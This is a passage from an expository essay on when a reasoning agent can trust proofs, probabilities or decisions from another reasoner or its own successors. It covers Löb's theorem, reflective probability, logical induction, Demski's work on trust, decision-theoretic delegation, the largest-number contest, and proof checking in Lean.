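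An agent with this belief has the same reason to accept a valid proof in L whether the proof is its own or someone else's. The assistant doesn't have to believe that L is sound. Nor does the agent have to trust the assistant's inference rules, and the assistant could even use an inconsistent logic, as long as it gives the agent only valid proofs in L.

In an exchange of comments, Demski asks what the agent would do differently because of this belief. If the belief is that L is sound, one can describe the agent as using a stronger logic, L′, consisting of L and this belief. Then L′ endorses proofs in L but not proofs in L′, so the agent can trust an assistant that uses only L, but not a copy of itself. If the belief is that L *together with this very belief* is sound, then L′ proves its own soundness and is inconsistent, unless L is very weak. If the belief doesn't affect the agent's reasoning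 or decisions, the original theorem still applies to the agent. As *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* also records, Demski doesn't accept that a belief about the meaning of L must stay outside every logic, since Tarski showed how a stronger logic can define truth for a weaker one.

The post's writer replies that both agents can hold the belief while accepting only proofs in L. This works if the assistant's only task is to deliver proofs, but not in the chain of three agents. Suppose L is PA. Agent 2 has no proof in PA that building agent 3 is safe, so it can't build agent 3 if it accepts only proofs in PA. If it builds agent 3 because it believes that PA is sound, agent 1 must trust that belief as well as proofs in PA, so agent 1 again needs a stronger theory than agent 2.

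The post is right that people rely on each other's proofs every day without proving that their shared methods are sound, but mathematicians don't act only on proofs. Demski later conceded that he was wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, and that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had only claimed that Löb's theorem naively seems to present an obstacle. The exchange still contains no design for an agent that acts only on proofs in L and can decide to build a copy of itself.

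## Trusting another reasoner's probabilities

An agent that acts on probabilities can partly trust another reasoner. If that reasoner gives a sentence probability 0.8, the agent can move its own probability toward 0.8 without first proving that the other's methods are sound. An agent that acts only on proofs can't partly accept another reasoner's conclusions, and Löb's theorem prevents it from fully accepting those of a reasoner as strong as itself. But even the simplest case of trusting probabilities, in which a reasoner trusts its own, leads to a version of the liar paradox.

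### A probability that describes itself

MIRI announced a "loophole" in Tarski's undefinability theorem in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had shown that a reasoner's language can contain a symbol P for the reasoner's own probabilities, including its probabilities for sentences that contain P. Their reflection principle requires, for every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

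$$a < P(A) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\bigl(\text{“}a < P(A) < b\text{”}\bigr) = 1.$$

If P(A) is 0.62, for example, the reasoner is certain that its probability for A lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and also between 0.6199 and 0.6201. It follows that if the reasoner gives a positive probability to P(A) lying between a and b inclusive, then P(A) does lie in that range.

Let H be the sentence "P(H) is below 1/2".

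1. Suppose P(H) is below 1/2. Then the reasoner is certain that it is, which makes it certain of H, so P(H) = 1. This is a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(H) is above 1/2. Then the reasoner is certain of that, which makes it certain that H is false, so P(H) = 0. This is also a contradiction.
3. P(H) is therefore exactly 1/2.

The reasoner can't know this exact value. If it were certain that P(H) = 1/2, it would be certain that H is false, and P(H) would be 0. It is certain only that P(H) lies in every interval around 1/2, such as 0.4999 to 0.5001, and it gives probability 1/2 to P(H) being slightly below 1/2. In the completions that contain H, P(H) differs from 1/2 by less than any ordinary fraction, much as the "proofs" of 0 = 1 in non-standard models are larger than any ordinary number. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) gives the same analysis of "You assign this statement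 a probability less than 30%".

The converse of the reflection principle also can't hold. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 1". If P(G) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that and hence of G, so P(G) would be 1. P(G) must therefore be 1, so the reasoner is wrongly certain that P(G) is below 1. The converse would require P(G) to actually be below 1, which is a contradiction. The reflection principle is consistent with this error because it is smaller than any positive rational number.

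### Why such a probability exists

The existence proof, which *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* outlines, applies to a theory T such as set theory:

1. Add the symbol P to the language, and consider all probabilities that are coherent over T in this larger language. Mixtures and limits of such probabilities are also coherent over T.
2. For each such probability Q, list every true statement of the form "Q(A) is strictly between a and b", writing P in place of Q.
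3. Let F(Q) be the set of coherent probabilities that are certain of everything on this list. It is never empty, because T has a model in which the symbol P stands for Q.
4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalises Brouwer's to maps that send each point to a set of points. It implies that some P belongs to F(P). This P is certain of its own description, as the reflection principle requires.

The sentence H shows why the list has to use open intervals. If Q(H) is below 1/2, the list contains H, so every probability in F(Q) gives H the value 1. If Q(H) is above 1/2, they all give it 0. If Q(H) is exactly 1/2, the list contains only intervals around 1/2, which leave H undecided, so F(Q) contains probabilities that give H any value from 0 to 1, including 1/2. If the list stated the exact value instead, F(Q) would allow only 0 when Q(H) is 1/2. The value given to H would then jump from 1 to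 0 without equaling Q(H), so no fixed point would exist.

A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* noticed that the draft stated the theorem only for sentences without the symbol P. That version is trivial, because a probability that takes only the values 0 and 1 satisfies it. Christiano replied that the proof already covered the larger language, which includes P, and that the statement was missing a prime mark. Once sentences like H are included, a probability that takes only the values 0 and 1 no longer satisfies the theorem.

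Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* proposes an alternative that adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth. Some self-referential sentences then have only a range of probabilities, which may run from 0 to 1. This avoids the infinitesimal errors, but the range doesn't give an agent a single price for a bet on such a sentence.

### Limits of probabilistic reflection

The proof doesn't provide a way to calculate P. No program could calculate it, because P is coherent over a theory that includes PA.

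The reasoner also can't be certain that it satisfies the reflection principle. If it were certain of this and of its own coherence, it could work through the argument about H and become certain that P(H) = 1/2. It would then conclude that H is false and give it probability 0, which contradicts P(H) = 1/2. The *Walkthrough* reports that nobody yet knew whether a reasoner could know that it satisfies a weaker but still useful principle. This matters for delegation because an agent that wants to build a copy of itself needs to know that the copy's probabilities are trustworthy, and the obvious reason to trust them would be that they satisfy the principle.

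An agent that uses a reflective P can also make bad choices. Suppose it can take either 5 dollars or a gamble that pays 10 dollars if a certain sentence is false and nothing if it is true. The sentence states that its own probability is below 0.1, so its probability is 0.1 and the gamble is worth 9 dollars. But a commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a reflective P under which the agent takes the 5 dollars. This agent is certain that it won't gamble, and the reflection principle does not restrict its beliefs about what would happen if it did. It may believe that the sentence would then probably be true and the gamble worth less than 5 dollars, so it refuses the gamble, as it expected to.

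The procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a button for a later one to press, also arises here. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) describes a dilemma in one model based on formal logic, where naive approaches either let an agent put off an important task forever or prevent it from justifying even obviously safe changes to itself. MIRI also mentions a technical report by Benja Fallenstein on procrastination in probabilistic logic. After a workshop in December 2013, Yudkowsky wrote up a related theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that applies to agents that rely on proofs. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only non-standard models, so each must contain a falsehood about the ordinary numbers.

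*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* works out a probabilistic version of the paradox. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, even programs that consult the device. Each agent asks the oracle how likely a later agent is to press the button. If the answer is below 1, the agent presses the button itself. If the answer is 1, the agent may press it or not.

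Let $b_i$ be the oracle's probability that agent i or a later one presses the button. If $b_i$ were below 1, then $b_{i+1}$ would be as well, so agent i would press and $b_i$ would be 1. Every $b_i$ must therefore be 1. But no agent has to press, since $b_{i+1} = 1$ is enough to make $b_i = 1$. The oracle can thus be certain that some agent will press the button even though none ever does. According to the post, Christiano's probabilistic logic fails in a similar way, though the proof is not exactly analogous.

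The paradox depends on an endless series of agents, since the last agent in a finite series would have nobody to wait for. One commenter found it hard to take seriously for that reason. The reply was that a person can see immediately that waiting forever fails, so a formal account that doesn't capture this leaves out part of human reasoning. Fallenstein suggested limiting agents to goals for which sufficiently late actions matter little. If each day's delay reduces the value of pressing by 10%, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent presses. But some goals may not be like this. One question raised in the same discussion was whether a flourishing civilisation that ends after some fixed time could ever be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely.

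### Trusting one's own later prices

A logical inductor is computable, so it avoids the first limit of the 2013 result, and it satisfies an approximate form of the reflection principle. If the probability it assigns on day n to the n-th sentence of an efficiently listed sequence lies between a and b by a fixed margin, then the probability it assigns that day to the claim that this probability lies between a and b approaches 1 as n grows.

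Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a theorem about trust in later prices. Let $A_1, A_2, \dots$ be an efficiently listed sequence of sentences, and let f(n) be a later day that is easy to compute, such as day $2^n$. Let $L_n$ be the sentence "the price of $A_n$ on day f(n) is above p". Roughly,

$$P_n(A_n \wedge L_n) \;\ge\; p\,P_n(L_n) - \varepsilon_n,$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks to 0 as n grows. If the inductor gives $L_n$ a probability that stays away from 0, dividing by it shows that the inductor's probability for $A_n$, given that its later price will exceed p, is at least about p. Today's inductor need not know what it will think later or why. (The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold at p with a gradual one, so that traders' orders stay continuous in the prices.)

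A trader enforces this relation. Suppose that p is 0.80 and today's price for $L_n$ is 0.30. The price of "$A_n$ and $L_n$" should then be at least about 0.24. If it is only 0.18, the trader buys one share of "$A_n$ and $L_n$" and sells 0.80 shares of $L_n$ for 0.24, which leaves it with 0.06.

- If the later price turns out to be 0.80 or less, $L_n$ is false. Both kinds of share are worthless, and the trader keeps the 0.06.
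- If the later price is above 0.80, the trader owes 0.80 on the shares of $L_n$ it sold. Its other share now pays exactly if $A_n$ is true. The trader sells a share of $A_n$ at the market price of more than 0.80, which covers the debt, and again keeps at least 0.06.

If such opportunities kept arising, the trader's worth would grow without limit, which the logical induction criterion forbids.

The argument requires that the trader can sell at the later price. If the 0.80 were only a probability announced by another reasoner, the trader might find no buyer above 0.80 in its own market, so its profit would not be guaranteed. The theorem therefore covers an inductor's own later prices but not an arbitrary reasoner's probabilities.

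Another reasoner may satisfy the logical induction criterion and still not deserve trust. Suppose one logical inductor works over PA and a second works over PA + ¬α, where α is again "PA is consistent". Since PA + ¬α is consistent, the second inductor satisfies the criterion even though its probability for ¬α approaches 1. The first inductor could predict this from the second's axioms, so seeing the second assign 0.99 to ¬α would give it no reason to raise its own probability.

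"Own later prices" also has a narrow meaning in the theorem, which covers the prices the inductor's program would compute on day f(n), not the numbers a machine displays after someone has altered the program.

### Trust as having no wish to modify the other

In *Understanding Trust* (March 2025), Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity to modify the other, it doesn't prefer to do so. Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are possible. The definition covers an agent's trust in its later self, a person's trust in an AI system, and an AI system's trust in a person. An AI system that trusts people in this way would not want to interfere when they try to shut it down.

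Their theorems concern Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent takes the action it would have committed to before making any observations. A policy is a table that lists an action for each possible observation. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole table at once by its expected utility, while UDT 1.0 chooses only the entry for the current observation and remains uncertain about the others.

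Choosing one entry at a time can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent makes two attempts, pressing a red or green button on each. An experimenter tells it which attempt it is on, but erases its memory of the first before the second. The agent wins 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it presses red on the other attempt with probability r, its expected winnings are 5r dollars for red and 10(1 − r) dollars for green. A UDT 1.0 agent therefore presses red whenever r is above 2/3, although pressing green both times would win more.

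Demski and colleagues first prove that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes modifying itself. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on what an agent does and not on how it produces that behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy behaves the same way from the start without it, so the two are equally good in a fair world.

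They find this unsatisfying because one calculation fixes every action in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. The theorem therefore doesn't meet the requirement, named after Vinge, that an agent should be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

A similar theorem holds for UDT 1.0 if the agent has no coordination problems like the one with the buttons. This means that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, the agent judges each of its entries at least as good as the corresponding actual entry. Suppose the agent preferred a self-modifying action. The equivalent policy without self-modification is just as good overall, so by assumption the agent judges its entry for the current observation at least as good as the self-modifying action, which contradicts the preference.

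This hardly explains trust either, because the agent's trust in its decisions follows from the theorem's assumption that the agent thinks well of them. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

A more careful theorem lets a UDT 1.0 agent reason about its own decision rule. The agent knows it will later choose the action with the highest expected utility, but not which action that is. The theorem allows only modifications that fix one entry of the policy and don't trigger further modifications. It also requires the agent to value "whatever I choose later" at least as highly as the best combination of actions it could specify now.

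This last assumption is a strong one. Suppose that an agent values two later actions at 10 and 6 by its present estimate, and expects to choose the better one with probability 0.9. It then values the unspecified later choice at 9.6. If it can modify itself now to guarantee the better action, without losing any value by doing so, it gains 0.4. The theorem assumes that this case doesn't arise. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates Vinge's requirement.

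The theorem also needs expectations about the agent's own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest using the 2013 framework for these, but concede that it is not computable. Logical induction is computable, but it doesn't combine easily with UDT, for two reasons. First, an inductor's early prices can be almost arbitrary, so a commitment that looks good at those prices may be a poor one. Second, on any day the inductor has priced only finitely many sentences, and a full description of its later prices would be longer than any sentence it has priced. Sam Eisenstat has proposed additional rules for such long sentences, but Demski and colleagues still have only conjectures about a theorem for computable agents.

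### When one inductor should trust another

Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) mentions a limited result by Eisenstat on self-preservation for agents that use logical induction. In the comments, Demski says he has lost interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem. He thinks that results about probabilities can be strong enough, and that it is better to show that a system as a whole keeps certain properties than to try to prove every action safe. He does not expect reflective oracles to be enough, because they let agents foresee one another's behaviour exactly.

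Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The 2025 theorems treat self-modification as a special class of actions whose effects are certain. In the follow-up, any action may disrupt the agent's later computation, with a probability that the agent estimates. This is more realistic, because a real reasoner can damage its judgement unintentionally.

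Demski has since made perfecting UDT a lower priority. He is now asking when a logical inductor that represents human scientific and philosophical progress should trust one that represents progress in AI, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

The human inductor can learn how far to trust the AI inductor's probabilities, at least for sentences it can soon check. If the AI inductor announces probabilities for such sentences, traders in the human inductor's market can follow the announcements whenever they have been reliable, and the market's prices should come to reflect this record. If 80% of the sentences announced at 0.80 turn out to be true, the human inductor's prices for such sentences should eventually average about 0.80.

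But people would most like to delegate the questions they can't check. The reasoner's accuracy on easy sentences then has to be evidence of its accuracy on hard ones, but an inductor could be excellent at finite calculations while using axioms that imply falsehoods about programs that never halt. A satisfactory theorem would need a condition connecting the two kinds of question. The self-trust theorem doesn't need one, because both prices belong to the same market.

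### Delegating every decision

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should leave a decision to an assistant. They assume both have coherent probabilities and maximise expected utility. For an unsolved mathematical problem, the possible states would have to be something like Hacking's personal worlds.

Suppose the principal and the assistant want the same things. The principal totally trusts the assistant if, for every quantity X and every number t,

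$$E\bigl(X \mid \text{the assistant expects } X \text{ to be at least } t\bigr) \ge t,$$

where E is the principal's expectation. If X is 1 when A is true and 0 otherwise, this means that on learning that the assistant's probability for A is at least 0.8, the principal's own probability would be at least 0.8. The self-trust theorem has the same form, with the later inductor as the assistant, but it holds only approximately and only for efficiently listed sentences.

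Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that a principal is willing to delegate every possible decision to an assistant with the same goals if and only if she totally trusts it. Total trust is necessary because, if it fails for some X and t, she would not delegate a choice between X and a certain payment of t. The assistant takes X when it expects X to be worth at least t, but in those cases the principal expects less than t on average, so she would do better to take the payment herself.

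Suppose the principal assigns A probability 1/2 and has two options. The first is worth 1 if A is true and −1 if A is false, and the second is worth the reverse. Her expected value for each is 0. The assistant assigns A probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false.

| | Assistant's expected payoff from betting on A | Assistant's expected payoff from betting against A | Assistant's choice | Actual payoff |
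|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | Bet on A | 1 |
| A is false | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | Bet against A | 1 |

Delegating is therefore worth 1. Delegating is never worse than deciding for herself, whatever the options, because the assistant's probabilities are closer to the truth than hers in every state. She totally trusts the assistant, even though the assistant is never certain.

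### Delegating only some decisions

Total trust asks for more than useful advice. Suppose a principal gives rain probability 1/2 and consults an underconfident forecaster, who announces 0.6 whenever it is going to rain and 0.4 whenever it isn't. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She should let the forecaster decide whether to buy it:

- At a price of up to 0.40, the forecaster always buys, as she would.
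- Between 0.40 and 0.60, the forecaster buys only when it is going to rain, which is better than she could do.
- Above 0.60, neither of them buys.

Yet she doesn't totally trust the forecaster, because an announcement of 0.6 would make her certain of rain. A different offer shows the cost. Let the ticket cost 0.90, and let the sale be cancelled unless the forecaster announces 0.6. The principal expects to gain 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 by accepting. The forecaster, who knows that it has announced 0.6, thinks the ticket is overpriced and refuses. She should therefore delegate simple bets on rain but not bets that depend on the forecast itself. (The assistant in the table would accept the corresponding offer, because it isn't certain of its own probabilities. When A is true, it still gives probability 0.2 to the case in which A is false and its probability for A is 0.1.)

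Delegating every decision is harder to justify if the assistant may also have different goals. Herrmann and colleagues consider a sufficiently rich set of actions and an assistant that knows its own beliefs and goals. They prove that the principal should delegate every decision only if learning those beliefs and goals would lead her to agree with the assistant's preferences among the actions.

A single kind of decision can tolerate some disagreement. In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 dollars with equal probability, and a principal who opens it expects to gain 2 dollars. Her assistant first learns one of the two amounts that the box does not contain. An assistant with her goals would open it unless the remaining amounts were −5 and 3, and she could expect about 2.33 dollars. Now suppose that opening the box also gives the assistant a private bonus of 4 or a private cost of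 3, with equal probability. It opens too often in one case and too rarely in the other, and delegating is worth only about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. If the private bonus or cost were 0.50, the assistant would make the same choices as one with her goals, and she should delegate despite the difference. (Their scoring formula puts the more biased assistant much further behind, because it counts a missed gain both as a loss and as the absence of a gain.)

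An assistant may also be able to take on better problems. In another example, the principal has access to three gambles that are worth 2, 0 and 0 when she chooses well, while the assistant has access to those three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. If each available gamble is equally likely to come up, she expects 0.67 on her own and 1.90 by delegating. She would still gain by delegating even if the assistant charged a fee of 1.

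For each of these calculations, the principal must know how the assistant's beliefs relate to the truth and how its goals relate to her interests. When similar decisions recur and mistakes do little harm, Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she can learn this by sometimes deciding herself, sometimes delegating, and comparing the results. They add that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

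## Leaving the standard of proof to other mathematicians or machines

An agent that can't decide which axioms to trust might adopt "whatever competent mathematicians accept" as its standard. A simple game shows where this standard becomes unclear. Aaronson's *Who Can Name the Bigger Number?* describes a contest in which two players have fifteen seconds to name a whole number on an index card, and the larger number wins. They may use ordinary words or mathematical notation, but a "reasonable modern mathematician" must be able to tell exactly which number they mean from the card and the published literature. "My opponent's number plus one" is not allowed, because the card alone does not determine it.

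In *Naming the largest number*, Simmons (2018) argues that the result depends on which mathematician judges the entries, and that this dependence is fundamental.

### Entries of increasing strength

A player might start with $3\uparrow^n 3$, a number of the form used in the Benford test, for a huge n such as $3\uparrow^3 3$. Anyone who accepts PA will accept this entry, because PA proves that $3\uparrow^n 3$ exists for every n. A finitist who accepts only primitive recursive arithmetic can't prove this general claim, and a proof for this particular n would be far too long to write down.

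A much stronger kind of entry, adapted slightly from Simmons, is a program M(A) that uses an axiom system A as follows:

1. Go through all strings of at most $10^{100}$ symbols, and find every proof in A that some program halts and outputs a number.
2. Run all these programs until they halt.
3. Output one more than the largest result.

If A proves only true statements about halting, every run in step 2 ends and M(A) produces a number. M(A) runs forever if it finds a proof with a false conclusion.

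Suppose Alice enters M(PA) and Bob enters a program that he can show halts using only reasoning available in PA. Simmons assumes that physical limits keep Bob's reasoning below $10^{50}$ symbols of English, and that translating it into a formal proof makes it at most $10^{50}$ times longer. Bob's proof then has at most $10^{100}$ symbols, so M(PA) runs his program in step 2 and Alice's number is larger.

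PA also proves that M(PA) halts, since it proves every true halting statement, but any such proof has more than $10^{100}$ symbols. Otherwise M(PA) would find the proof and run a copy of itself, which would run another copy, and so on forever. Alice can instead argue in a few lines that M(PA) halts because PA's theorems about halting are true. A judge has to accept that premise, which PA does not prove but set theory does. Replacing PA with set theory in this construction gives a much larger number, but the judge then has to trust set theory.

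Each entry in the following table names a larger number than the one above it, if both name a number. An inaccessible cardinal is, roughly, a stage in the construction of sets that set theory's rules for forming sets can't reach from below.

| Entry | What a judge has to accept |
|---|---|
| $3\uparrow^n 3$ for $n = 3\uparrow^3 3$ | Enough induction to show that $3\uparrow^n 3$ exists for every n |
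| M(PA) | PA's theorems about halting are true |
| M(set theory) | Set theory's theorems about halting are true |
| M(set theory with an inaccessible cardinal) | The theorems of this stronger theory about halting are true |
| The largest output of any halting program with at most $10^{100}$ symbols | Every program either halts or does not, even if nobody can find out which |
| The largest number definable in the language of arithmetic with at most $10^{100}$ symbols | Every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false |
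| The largest number definable in the language of set theory with at most $10^{100}$ symbols | Every sentence about all sets is either true or false |

A judge who accepts an entry need not accept all the smaller ones. Someone who trusts PA but doubts set theory can reject M(set theory) and still accept the largest output of any halting program with at most $10^{100}$ symbols, because PA proves that this number exists. A constructivist may hold that a statement is true or false only if there is a way to find out which, and so could accept M(PA) but reject the largest output. If Alice enters M(PA) and Bob enters the largest output, Bob wins with the judge who trusts PA, and Alice wins with the constructivist.

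Judges who accept set theory disagree too. Some reject the last entry in the table because they think the construction of sets never ends, so statements about all sets have no definite truth value. Others disagree about stronger axioms. Simmons reports that some logicians find intuitive support for axioms as strong as "remarkable" cardinals, but he sees none even for the weaker Mahlo cardinals.

### Does the judge always matter?

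The argument has three premises:

1. A judge counts an entry only if she is convinced that it names a number.
2. For any sound axiom system that a judge accepts, there is a short entry that is valid but larger than any entry for which the system has a proof of feasible length.
3. Competent mathematicians accept different systems, and the rules of the contest do not favour one of them.

M(A) establishes the second premise for systems that can describe computations. The third premise is true, but the contest exaggerates its importance because players look for entries on which judges disagree. Horsten observes in *Reflection in the Mathematical Sciences* that mathematicians almost universally accept standard set theory, and most would go slightly further. They would consider the Riemann hypothesis proved if someone proved it using an inaccessible cardinal. Ordinary theorems usually need much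 weaker axioms. Simmons cites Harvey Friedman's conjecture that every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics* that can be stated in arithmetic has a proof in a system much weaker than PA. An agent that wants to know about twin primes will therefore probably get the same answer from nearly any judge who has seen a proof.

Choosing the judge in advance removes the dependence but creates other problems. If the judge demands a written proof in a fixed axiom system, the best strategy is to enter M(A) with the largest bound for which the proof of halting still fits on the paper, so the player who can write smallest wins. If the judge is open to arguments instead, Simmons thinks that someone who accepts A will find it hard to reject the stronger system that adds A's soundness, and then the next one. This argument relies on a form of implicit commitment, which critics deny, so a judge may reasonably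 stop. The agent must then choose between a judge who stops at PA and one who goes on to inaccessible cardinals, which is nearly the same problem as choosing the axioms. The judge's verdict may also depend on which arguments she hears first.

Suppose that only programs count as entries. Whether a program halts doesn't depend on anyone's philosophy, so one of two valid entries is larger whatever the judges think. The judges may still give different verdicts because they can't wait for the programs to finish, but then they disagree about evidence, and a judge who rejects M(set theory) may be rejecting a valid entry. Simmons's word "fundamental" therefore seems right for entries whose meaning is in dispute, but too strong for programs. Many practical questions are about computations, so an agent can treat the judges' verdicts on them as evidence of varying quality about a definite fact.

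Stronger axioms give larger numbers but are less likely to be sound. Suppose Alice gives probability 0.99 that set theory proves only true statements about halting, and 0.90 that it would still do so with some large cardinal axiom added. She is certain that PA is sound and expects Bob to enter M(set theory) with probability r and M(PA) otherwise. If she enters M(set theory), she wins with probability 0.99(1 − r), since the players tie if Bob enters it too. If she adds the stronger axiom, she wins with probability 0.90, which is better if r is above 1/11. However, it is hard to say how Alice should arrive at 0.90. Simmons doubts that any existing theory of mathematical probability can model the usual heuristic arguments for measurable cardinals, whose existence is one of the stronger axioms.

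### Relying on what others say

Mathematicians constantly rely on theorems they have not checked. Horsten describes how a proof cites theorems from textbooks and colleagues, and the proofs of those theorems cite others. An individual can take these theorems on trust, but the mathematical community has nobody else to defer to. An agent can therefore use "whatever competent mathematicians accept" as its standard of proof only if other people use a different standard. If every mathematician accepted whatever the rest accepted, they would never discover that a theorem in the textbooks was false.

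The community's standard has also changed over time. Many of Leonhard Euler's arguments about infinite sums would not satisfy a journal today. Some philosophers conclude that a proof is always a proof for some community, while others follow Gödel, who described a proof as a sequence of thoughts that convinces a sound mind. A common compromise is that mathematicians should be able to turn a genuine proof into a formal derivation with enough work. This explains why they rarely disagree about whether a theorem has been proved, but they almost never write out the derivation.

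Mathematicians also don't always wait for a correct text before accepting a result. Horsten retells a story from the logician Yiannis Moschovakis, who as a student found a significant mistake in Paul Cohen's manuscript on the independence of the continuum hypothesis. His supervisor told him that the mistake was already known and could be fixed, and that he should go back and try to understand the result. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, describe a similar attitude to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. The mathematicians involved believe that it contains many errors, but expect experts to be able to correct them without substantial new mathematics. One reason for this confidence is that someone would have noticed a serious error by now, but the strength of that reason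 depends on how many people have checked the proof.

The philosopher Tyler Burge gives a general account of when such reliance is reasonable. He distinguishes a justification, which consists of reasons, from an entitlement, which does not require the believer to have any. If a stranger tells you the way to the station, you are entitled to believe her without evidence that she is reliable, unless you have reason to doubt her. In papers from the 1990s, Burge argued that someone who learns of a theorem from a friend can know it a priori, because hearing the words only triggers an understanding of what they mean. According to Horsten, he later retreated from this conclusion.

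Entitlement would let an agent accept what a colleague says without first proving that the colleague's methods are sound, so Löb's theorem does not prevent it. But entitlement has limits. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his own powers. Horsten thinks we would have to test Norman before relying on him, because other people don't seem to have such powers, which gives us grounds for doubt. An unfamiliar reasoner whose methods nobody understands is more like Norman than like a colleague. Entitlement also gives the agent no probability to bet on, whereas total trust at least relates the agent's probabilities to its adviser's.

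### Arguments that depend on their author

Kenny Easwaran proposed in 2009 that a proof must be transferable, meaning that a relevant expert will become convinced of the conclusion just by considering each step, without having to trust the author. Tanswell and Berg explain that this condition excludes some extremely reliable arguments, such as those that use the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers.

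To test an odd number n, write n − 1 as $2^s d$ with d odd, and choose a base a between 1 and n − 1. The base passes if $a^d$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, or if one of

$$a^d,\ a^{2d},\ a^{4d},\ \dots,\ a^{2^{s-1}d}$$

leaves remainder n − 1. If n is prime, every base passes. If n is an odd composite number above 9, at most a quarter of them do, so the chance that it passes with 50 random bases is below $10^{-30}$.

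Suppose that an author claims that 65 is prime and reports that the bases 8, 18 and 47 all pass. An expert can check that they do. For example, 8² is 64, which is n − 1. But 65 is 5 × 13, and only six of its 64 bases pass: 1, 8, 18, 47, 57 and 64. The probability that three bases chosen at random would all pass is less than one in a thousand. The report is therefore strong evidence if the author chose the bases at random, and worthless if the author selected ones that pass. The expert cannot tell from the written steps how the author chose them.

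The same problem is serious for numbers that nobody can factor by hand. About one in 690 odd numbers with 600 digits is prime. If an honest tester reports that such a number has passed with 50 random bases, the probability that it is composite is below $10^{-27}$. If the tester would fake a pass for one composite number in a million, the probability rises to about 0.07%, almost all of it from the chance of a faked pass. An agent can avoid relying on the tester by choosing its own bases and running the test itself, so an argument that isn't transferable can still give the person who carries it out an excellent reason for belief.

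One objection to giving proofs a special status is that a long traditional proof may be more likely to contain an error than a Miller–Rabin test is to give a wrong answer. This is a good objection to excluding the test as unreliable, but Easwaran excludes it for a different reason. A more difficult case is the four colour theorem, which states that four colours suffice for any map on a plane. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer that, according to Horsten, checked 1,834 configurations in 1,000 hours. Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician had seen a proof, so the theorem rested on an experiment. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that traditional proofs also depend on the empirical assumption that people have calculated correctly.

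Mathematicians have largely accepted the four colour theorem, although no expert could read every case in the proof. It seems best to understand transferability as a condition on a proof's steps rather than on the time a reader has to check them. The complete record of the computer's work would convince an expert with unlimited time, while a list of 50 passing bases would not. In this sense the four colour proof is transferable, but a reader with limited time still has to trust the computer.

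### What a proof checker leaves to trust

With a proof assistant such as Lean, the reader has to trust only a few things. People or programs write a proof in a formal language, and a small part of the software, the kernel, checks every step, so the reader doesn't have to trust the proof's author. Errors elsewhere in the software may prevent someone from finding a proof, but they can't make a correct kernel accept an invalid one.

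The kernel or the hardware that runs it may contain an error. Tanswell and Berg recall that early Pentium processors got certain divisions wrong, which a mathematician noticed while generating sets of primes. They quote Kevin Buzzard's reply to such worries, that "you can choose your level of paranoia". A doubtful reader can run the check on another machine or with an independently written kernel. Georges Gonthier formalised the whole proof of the four colour theorem.

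A checked proof also depends on its axioms, which rechecking the proof doesn't test. Even if an agent can prove in its own theory T that a proof-checking kernel accepts only valid proofs in T, Löb's theorem generally prevents the agent from proving in T, in advance, that whatever the kernel certifies is true.

Finally, the formal statement has to mean what the reader thinks it means. Suppose someone formalises the twin prime conjecture as "for every x there are different primes p and q above x with p − q at most 2". This omits the condition that p is larger than q, so any two primes above x satisfy it if p is the smaller, because p − q is then negative. The kernel would rightly accept a short proof using the fact that there are infinitely many primes, and a careless reader would believe that the conjecture had been settled.

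Proofs by language models make this last point more important. Terence Tao predicted in 2024 that mathematicians would explain their proofs to such a model, which would formalise them in Lean as they went along. Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs from language models can't provide properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. Their main argument resembles Saul Kripke's puzzle about rule-following, which asks what makes it true that someone means addition and not another operation that has given the same results so far. They argue that we similarly can't be confident that a model has settled on the same concepts as human mathematicians. They add that people find a model's proofs harder to check than human ones, and that neither human checking nor computer verification can supply the missing justification. This conclusion seems too strong for a proof that a kernel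 has accepted, since the kernel's check does not depend on what concepts, if any, the model used to find the proof. The worry still applies if the model also translated the question into the formal language, so someone then has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the original question.
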